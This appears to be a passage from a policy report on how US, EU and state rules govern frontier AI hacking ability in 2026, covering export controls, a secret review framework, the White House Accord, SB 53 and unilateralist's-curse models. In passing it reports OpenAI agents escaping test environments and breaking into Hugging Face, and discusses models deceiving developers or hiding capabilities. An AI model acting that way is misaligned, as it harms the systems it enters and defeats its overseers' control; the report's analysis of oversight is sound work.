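The administration cited national security. Homeland Security News Wire says two developments reportedly prompted the decision: unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and users could bypass the safeguards on public models in limited cases. If so, the government acted because it doubted the safeguards, not because the models' hacking ability had suddenly changed. Of the three judgements behind a release, it disagreed with Anthropic's on how much harm the models would do with safeguards in place.

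The standard the government applied is unclear. GPT-5.5 had stayed on sale after AISI found a way past all its safeguards. The classified benchmark wasn't due until August, so the government can't have relied on the finished version in June.

Outsiders know just as little about why the shutdown ended. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that the government had evaluated models, kept them off the market and let them return, and that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make a model safe enough. De Mooy also found no published criteria or defined path to reinstatement. Anthropic may have fixed a specific weakness, or officials may have changed their minds. To avoid the same treatment, another developer would need to know which of these happened.

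An export-control order may have less effect on some other companies. This order had a large effect because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer that verified every customer's nationality could cut off foreign nationals and keep selling to Americans. If a developer had already released a model's weights, an order could only stop it from distributing more copies.

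The courts might also limit what the government can do. The First Amendment forbids most "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get official permission before expressing something. Encode, an AI policy group, reproduces reporting that a pre-approval system could violate it if the law treats models as partly speech. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called such questions the most important legal ones in AI after the June events. He expected courts to settle them eventually but thought national security issues would make that difficult. It is unclear how well the argument would work against an export control like the June order, which restricted who could use a product but didn't require Anthropic to seek permission to publish it.

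### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, The Next Web reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of partners, a limited rollout that De Mooy says lasted two weeks. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

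OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But it had just watched the government put its main competitor's best models out of use, so refusing was obviously risky. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. OpenAI may also have agreed with some of the government's concerns, so the episode doesn't show what it would have done without the pressure.

The request also affected who chose the early users, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided for themselves. In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that officials had begun dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases.

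Altman's description and the official's denial are hard to reconcile, unless the official meant only that the government doesn't approve releases to the general public. In practice, limiting access to a list of permitted customers works like approving a release to them and refusing it to everyone else. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access by early August and found no published rules for getting it. The executive order described the selection as a collaboration between developers and the government, which leaves open who decides if they disagree.

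### A finished framework that the public can't read

In late July the review system was close to completion, but Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August but didn't publish it. According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the companies have to release a review's results or even say whether they took part.

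OpenAI is the best-documented participant. Altman said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive". The public doesn't know how Astra did on the classified benchmark or whether the government asked for any changes. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

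The benchmark could answer part of the question that Anthropic and OpenAI left open in spring. If the NSA gave both companies' models the same tests under the same conditions, it would avoid the differences in versions and token budgets that complicate public comparisons, and would know which was better at hacking. But under the order, officials should share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a hospital choosing between two products, or a rival developer deciding how cautious to be, may learn nothing from them.

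The public may also be getting less information about American testing. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, to stop publishing its model assessments.

Some people see a good case for secrecy. A columnist at Semafor, which reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no safety standard to hide. He thinks the review is useful because it shows officials what is coming. A government would want to keep that knowledge private because it could help with both defence and offensive hacking. It is also harder for developers to train a model to pass secret tests, and a published list of the attacks the government fears most could give criminals ideas.

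These are good reasons to hide the test questions and results, but they don't justify keeping the whole framework secret, including its time limit. De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption long used published limits, such as key length in bits, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She would also like the framework to specify what happens when the review period ends. She would prefer that the developer then be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons.

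Secrecy may also favour the largest companies. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that big companies received a preview of the framework, that open-source developers were mostly left out, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted it published. Semafor cites a report that the vetting would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, small developers have less to fear from the review, but they can't tell whether it would cover a future model of theirs.

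The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI has published some of the most detailed independent evidence on hacking ability, so outsiders would have much less evidence if American rules kept new models from AISI until after release.

### The Accord and its auditors

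On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order Trump issued the same day, which told the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises the one-page Accord's four layers in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models and prevent them from hacking or otherwise gaining access they shouldn't have, and an internal team that makes sure they work. An external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly. An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and receives the reports.

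The commitments are voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Accord says only that turning them into law may make sense "over time". By late November there was still "no real enforcement", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other senior officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The group has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Clayton said that it was considering mandatory reports of AI incidents, and that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat". He also said the government wasn't trying to hold developers back.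 Officials would learn from incident reports what had gone wrong, usually after a model was already in use, but a reporting requirement wouldn't give them the power to stop a release.

Officials met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

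The auditors probably won't check a cyber threshold. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the statement, which says the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity". Alignment means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The controls' stated purpose is to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. Cyber thresholds mostly concern how much a model would help a human attacker, so even a perfectly obedient model could cross one.

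In Astra's case, an auditor working under the Accord could check whether OpenAI's alarms went off when a model left its test environment, and whether staff paused the work as they were supposed to. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical, or whether OpenAI should have halted development in August.

The Accord doesn't prevent a broader audit. A company could include its threshold decisions in its internal standards and ask the auditor to review them. Even a narrow audit could produce some of the missing evidence about safeguards if it tested how often classifiers let malicious requests through. But the auditor would still measure each company against its own policy, and xAI had no cyber threshold in January. The audit reports also go to a committee of the company's own board, whose members could decide to release the model despite a damaging finding.

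### Who delayed releases in the autumn?

The known release delays between late September and early December were the developers' own decisions. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers had raised concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits users set or at telling them what it had done.

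Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) attributes the gap of nearly two months to OpenAI's work on stronger safeguards. OpenAI also rated this model Critical for cyber risk, as thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Either the government had no serious objection to selling such a model with safeguards, or it resolved any objection in private.

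Anthropic also pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Axios. On 30 November, both companies used their own pauses to argue for stricter rules, Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

This makes the events of the summer look more like an emergency than the start of regular government control over releases. The evidence is weak, though, because the government's reviews are confidential. If officials had asked a company in October to wait another week or to drop some customers, neither side would have had to announce it, and the company could have just set a later release date.

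### Approval in all but name?

Several commentators think the United States already has a licensing system for AI models, whatever the executive order says. LawAI wrote that the White House had abruptly created a "de facto licensing regime", and the title of Conner's article uses almost the same phrase. Cato argued that the order may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can go on sale.

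The events of 2026 only partly match an ordinary licensing system. Under such a system, a company has to apply before it sells a product, an authority can refuse, and selling without permission is illegal.

| Government action | Could the developer refuse? | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Anthropic disabled both models for 19 days, after they had gone on sale |
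| Request about GPT-5.6 | Formally yes | OpenAI limited access for two weeks |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Formally yes | OpenAI submitted Astra and then released it |
| White House Accord | Yes | No effect on any particular release |

GPT-5.6 is the strongest example for the critics. If Altman described the arrangement accurately, the government had to approve each early customer before that customer could use the model. Fable 5 fits the critics' argument less well. Anthropic put it on sale a week after Trump signed the executive order, and the government stepped in three days later, so the intervention was closer to a product recall than to a refused licence.

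The recall still affects what developers do before later releases. A developer that skips the voluntary review risks having officials cut off its foreign users within days, and it may then have to shut the model down for everyone. Taking part doesn't rule out such an order, but it gives the developer a chance to hear objections before customers depend on the model. American companies with large public services therefore have a strong reason to submit their best models, even though no law requires it.

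The autumn arrangement fell short of licensing, however. No law obliges developers to apply, and the bills that would introduce mandatory evaluations had not passed by late November, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving the government authority to block training or releases, and argued that only a law could make every company comply. Anthropic had already been subject to the export-control order, and he evidently thought such powers were not enough.

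Even a real licensing power would come too late for some dangers. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose comments Encode reproduces, argues that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release wouldn't reduce those risks, and they could extend the time when only the developer can study the model. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation, so no decision about public release could have prevented it.

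The clearest test would come if an American developer released a model above the classified threshold without submitting it for review. If the government did nothing, the review would be voluntary in practice as well as in form. But outsiders might not notice, because the threshold is secret and companies don't have to say whether they took part in the review.

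## Does any binding law set a cyber threshold?

The main AI laws in the European Union and three American states don't specify how good at hacking a model may be before its developer has to restrict it. Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for other things, such as the computing power used to train a model, its developer's revenue, and the deaths or damage that make an incident catastrophic. Each developer chooses its own threshold for hacking ability, and the law then requires the developer to follow what it wrote. The US government has its own cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409, but the only consequence the order attaches to it is a voluntary review.

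| Law | Who writes the cyber threshold | Who runs the tests | Who verifies the result | Who enforces a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The developer, which must justify it | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the European Commission can run its own | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission, through fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The developer | No designated body | The Attorney General, through fines |
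| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer | No clear mechanism yet | The Attorney General and a new state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The Attorney General, through fines |

### The European Union

The AI Act gives its regulator more power over developers than any of the three state laws does. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, developers of such models must notify the AI Office, evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the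 developer releases the model's weights, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that cyber offence is one of the risks these developers must address, but the Act doesn't define an unacceptable level of it. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers models that could enable large, sophisticated attacks, either by reducing the skill attackers need or by increasing the damage they can do.

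Under the Code, developers define their own risk tiers for cyber offence and their own criteria for accepting the risk. But the tiers must describe measurable capabilities, at least one tier must be above what the model has reached, and the developer must justify its choices and leave a margin for error. OpenAI could use its High and Critical levels while another company used different ones, and both could comply. A regulator could still reasonably ask OpenAI how it measures whether a model can attack "many" critical systems.

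The Code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Under the first exception, a company doesn't have to arrange a new outside test for every minor update. But the company is also left to argue that an update is minor, which is hard to judge because AISI has seen scores change noticeably between versions of the same model.

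OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are among the signatories. In summer 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. So when Anthropic and OpenAI made their opposite decisions in April 2026, the Act already applied to any such model they put on the European market, but the Commission could not yet fine them for breaking it.

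The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people for this work. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

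The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission didn't name the developers that received these. Other requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The safety requests were a response to incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, not to a disagreement about who should be allowed to use the models.

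By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 stresses that a request for information is neither a finding of wrongdoing nor a penalty. If a reply is inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, and the Commission is building secure test environments for that purpose. This would make the Commission the only body in the table able to both test a model and take it off the market. If it withdrew a model because of its hacking ability, it would have to explain how much ability was too much, and other developers would probably treat that explanation as a threshold.

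### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state doesn't set these thresholds or require a particular test.

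With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore raise its own threshold and explain the change afterwards.

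The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. A chemical or biological attack qualifies if the model gave expert-level assistance, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" or evaded its developer's or user's control.

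This definition excludes much of the risk that cyber thresholds are meant to address. Rowan, the invented model, can exploit flaws but needs a human to choose its targets. Suppose a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital chain, causing $2 billion in damage. If the criminal picked each target and approved each step, the attack probably wouldn't meet the definition. A model that helped the same criminal make a nerve agent would meet it, even if he supervised everything. Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds largely concern people who become more dangerous with a model's help, and a developer could argue that SB 53 doesn't make promises about such people enforceable.

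A company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the framework rules cover. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law does not give any official the power to delay a release.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law doesn't require them. In September 2026 California instead passed two laws about the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks and can't accept fees that depend on their findings. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB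 813* (2026) doesn't require developers to hire one, but they might still want to because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a model can take such an audit into account.

The companion law, AB 1405, covers audits of whether AI companies comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits, and that they must follow rules on conflicts of interest. For example, an auditor can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Together the laws should make audits more trustworthy, but neither requires a developer to have its cyber threshold checked.

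### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Under the act, developers publish frameworks that explain their approach to catastrophic-risk thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Legislators have amended the act, which now closely resembles SB 53. They adopted California's $500 million revenue test and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving a limit of $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

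Unlike California, New York has a new office within its Department of Financial Services to administer its law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can write rules. If its authority covers the content of frameworks, it could ask developers to define terms such as "hardened" or to report their results in a common format, without the legislature having to choose a level of hacking ability.

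*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Developers must publish a framework and undergo annual audits from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

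The May text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including documents that the public sees only with redactions. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

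An Illinois audit could settle some of the questions about OpenAI's handling of Astra. An auditor could read the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, find out when OpenAI adopted its standards for a Critical model, and compare those dates with the training records. But under the May text, the auditor would assess only whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, including the developer's own framework. The auditor would not judge whether the framework was strict enough or have to repeat the hacking tests, so a developer with a very high threshold could receive a clean report for a dangerous model.

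### Britain and China

Britain has one of the best public testing bodies, AISI, but it tests models under voluntary agreements, and no British statute requires a developer to write a cyber threshold or delay a release because of AISI's results. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are binding on services open to the public. They require some providers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government, but they deal mainly with content and data and don't set a threshold for hacking ability. Chinese developers also come under the AI Act if they put models on the European market, and Arab 48 reports that some received the Commission's August requests.

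### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The group claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself going rogue, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding its capabilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

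OpenAI said the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In OpenAI's view, a model needed those safeguards only if it was High in cybersecurity and could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not work that way. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

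The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. The group also said that even if the rule had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

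California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't itself sue under SB 53, and the law doesn't require the Attorney General to announce a decision not to sue. A complaint could therefore end without the public learning whether the state thought OpenAI was right, found the case too weak or never looked into it.

If the Attorney General sued, the first dispute would be about what OpenAI had promised. If the promise covered every model that is High in cybersecurity, the state would need to show that the safeguards were missing, which it could do with company records. On OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself can't measure definitively. The state would probably also have to connect the promise to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

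SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A plausible reading of an ambiguous framework would therefore help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public. The exception doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow the framework, so a company that broke a clear promise could be liable even if it thought it had kept it. If the promise was unclear, though, the state may struggle to show that the company broke it.

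### Do these laws reward weaker promises?

A regulator can enforce parts of a vague framework. It can check whether a company published a system card, whether its safety committee met before a release, and whether the safeguards it described existed. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. A regulator would have much more trouble proving that safeguards failed this test, because the framework lets OpenAI judge what is sufficient.

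Suppose Alder, one of the two invented developers from earlier, promises to sell a model that completes a certain cyber range only after independent testers have spent 40 hours trying and failing to get past its safeguards. Birch promises only to apply "safeguards that we consider appropriate". Both then release equally capable models after 30 hours of outside testing. California could fine Alder up to $1 million for breaking its promise, but it could fine Birch only if it showed that Birch hadn't actually considered its safeguards appropriate.

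If Alder's lawyers noticed this, they would advise the company to write more like Birch. They might also advise against precautionary labels like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex, which the complaint relied on. A company that resolved its doubts about a model in its own favour would have fewer promises to break. It still could not legally make misleading statements about the risk, but the good-faith exception would protect it if its doubts had been real.

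So far there is little evidence that the laws have weakened companies' promises. Stelling and colleagues had already found vague wording in most of the frameworks they assessed in 2025, so companies were vague even without the law as a reason. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused the decision.

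OpenAI's legal compliance document from May 2026 is partial evidence to the contrary. Its figures for serious harm are close to SB 53's and far below those in OpenAI's older framework. The law seems to have led OpenAI towards a stricter definition on the one point where legislators had chosen a number. The law doesn't set hacking thresholds, and those in the document largely repeat OpenAI's old wording.

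The penalties are also small compared with what a frontier developer can earn from a release, so companies probably worry more about bad publicity. Publicity can discourage a company from weakening its promises, because customers and employees may object and SB 53 requires it to give reasons for a material change. But besides the $1 million penalty, a lawsuit would expose a company to legal fees and a public finding that it broke its own safety rules, and a vaguer promise would reduce both risks.

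Annual audits could discourage vague promises, because an auditor who can't tell whether a company kept a promise could say so in a published report. But audits could also encourage companies to promise less, since that makes a clean report easier to earn. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York had no clear way to verify compliance when Illinois took up audits, so nobody has yet seen how developers behave when an outsider checks every year.

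### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of these laws regard them as unfinished. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later laws can rest on better evidence. Until those laws exist, companies design the protections and the government checks their claims.

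This argument is strong for cyber thresholds. If a legislature had set a pass mark on AISI's hacking tasks in 2025, the best models would have exceeded it within months. Disclosure also made The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex possible. The group could compare OpenAI's actions with its promises only because OpenAI had published its framework and the model's rating.

The study calls for stronger evaluation and for the state to receive enough information about serious incidents. It doesn't claim that California already has good verification. Its writers know the subject well, but one has since taken a job at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives the incident reports.

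Regulators need more information than SB 53's incident rules require. The law requires a report when harm from a catastrophic risk occurs, when a loss of control or a theft of weights causes injury or death, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but nobody died and the damage was not on the scale of $1 billion. Unless the deception rule applied, OpenAI may not have had to report one of the year's most informative hacking incidents to California.

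The state's first public summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027. It will anonymize and combine the reports, so readers may not be able to trace an incident to a particular model or threshold. The summaries of risk from internal use stay confidential, and companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. These limits are partly justified because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals repeat the attack.

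SB 53 also doesn't require developers to run the same tests or count success the same way. California could collect such reports for years and still be unable to tell which company's model was better at hacking, so it would have little basis for choosing a common threshold.

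## Does the least cautious developer decide for everyone?

Without a common legal threshold, any developer with a capable enough model can release it, whatever its competitors think of the danger. If five companies have such a model and four decide against releasing theirs, the fifth can still make one available to the public. Whether the fifth company has decided for everyone depends on how similar the models are, how well each company guards its own, and how the other four respond.

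### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can carry out an act that affects everybody. It assumes that all the members want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of the act, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The most optimistic estimate therefore decides whether the act happens, and a harmful act goes ahead if just one member overestimates its value badly enough. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

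One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If p is the chance that one member wrongly thinks the act worthwhile, and N members make independent estimates, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

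1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that releasing a certain model has a true value of −1, and that developers' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the model only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that five developers all hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 58%. That chance would be about 29% with two developers and 82% with ten.

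Every developer in this example judges correctly 84% of the time, and none is greedy. A company that releases a model its competitors consider too dangerous may therefore be just as careful and well-meaning as they are. But if it is the only one of five to favour release, it has good reason to doubt its own estimate.

### When developers share their mistakes

The 58% figure assumes the developers make their mistakes independently. But they read the same research and use some of the same tests, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The table shows how much this matters for the same harmful release, and what would happen if the five developers decided together.

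| How five developers decide | Chance of the harmful release |
|---|---|
| Each alone, with independent errors | 58% |
| Each alone, with a correlation of 0.5 between errors | 41% |
| Each alone, with identical errors | 16% |
| By majority vote, with independent errors | 3% |
| On the average of their independent estimates | 1% |

Shared errors make it less likely that one developer alone will be too optimistic, but they also remove the protection of a group decision. If all five developers make the same mistake, a majority vote goes wrong 16% of the time, instead of 3% when their errors are independent, and no company is left to object. This could happen if they all relied on the same cyber range and it made real attacks look harder, or easier, than they are.

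Pooling independent estimates works best in this example, but a shared test score is only a small part of an estimate. AISI's results gave everyone similar evidence about what Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could do. They provided much less evidence about how well each company's safeguards would hold up, and none about how much defenders would gain from wider access.

### Where the curse doesn't fit

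Bostrom and colleagues assume that the act has the same value whoever carries it out. This assumption often fails because developers release different models with different safeguards. In the earlier example, Alder's safeguards would leave $400 million of the $800 million in added yearly damage, and Birch's would leave only $40 million. If each release brought $100 million a year in benefits, Birch would be right to release its model and Alder would be right not to.

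The order of release also matters. Suppose criminals use whichever model is easier to misuse. If Alder has already released its model, Birch's release adds almost nothing to the $400 million. If Birch released first, Alder's release adds $360 million. Developers sometimes argue that they should answer only for the harm a release adds to what is already possible. This marginal-harm argument is a good one for Birch if Alder released first, but it doesn't excuse the $360 million that Alder adds by releasing second.

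If Alder has already released a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, Birch should still be careful about assuming that releasing a similar model adds little risk. Birch's model may find flaws that Alder's misses or cost less to run, and criminals can switch to it if Alder closes their accounts. The benefits of Birch's release are also smaller if defenders can already use Alder's model, because Birch can count only what its own model adds.

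Total harm in this example depends mostly on the weakest safeguards. The extreme case is an open-weight release, which the developer can neither guard nor take back. Once a model of a given ability is free to download, the filters on every other model of that ability protect people much less, so one developer has decided for everyone, at least for that level of ability. Bostrom and colleagues expect the unilateralist's curse to be milder when people can undo the act. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, though harm may come before anyone notices the mistake.

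The formula also treats release as a yes-or-no choice, but developers can give a model to a few partners, to verified professionals, or to everyone with safeguards in place. In spring 2026 OpenAI, the less cautious company, decided when the public got a model of that class with safeguards, but it did not decide who could use Anthropic's largely unblocked model.

### When caution is the mistake

A developer can also be wrong to hold back. If release would have a true value of +1, each of five developers with the same errors as before wrongly declines 16% of the time, but all five do so only about once in 10,000 cases. If one developer is overcautious, another will therefore usually release. When only one company has the model and wrongly withholds it, defenders go without it until a competitor catches up. The risk of excessive caution is therefore greatest when one company is far ahead. As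 others catch up, that risk falls and the risk of excessive optimism rises.

When a plan needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic member decides instead of the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues include such cases in the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four support.

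The same kind of honest error that leads to harmful releases can also block a useful joint pause. Suppose five developers consider withholding their models for six weeks so that software maintainers can repair the flaws the models have found. The plan works only if all five join, and its true value is +1. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 58%.

### What happens when developers race

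Developers also compete, which the unilateralist's curse leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI first.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so each precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

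Each team gives its own success a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose.

Less enmity always makes the race safer in this model, and so does a larger μ. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The less obvious result is about what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster for a few cases, calculated from the formulas and rounded:

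| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

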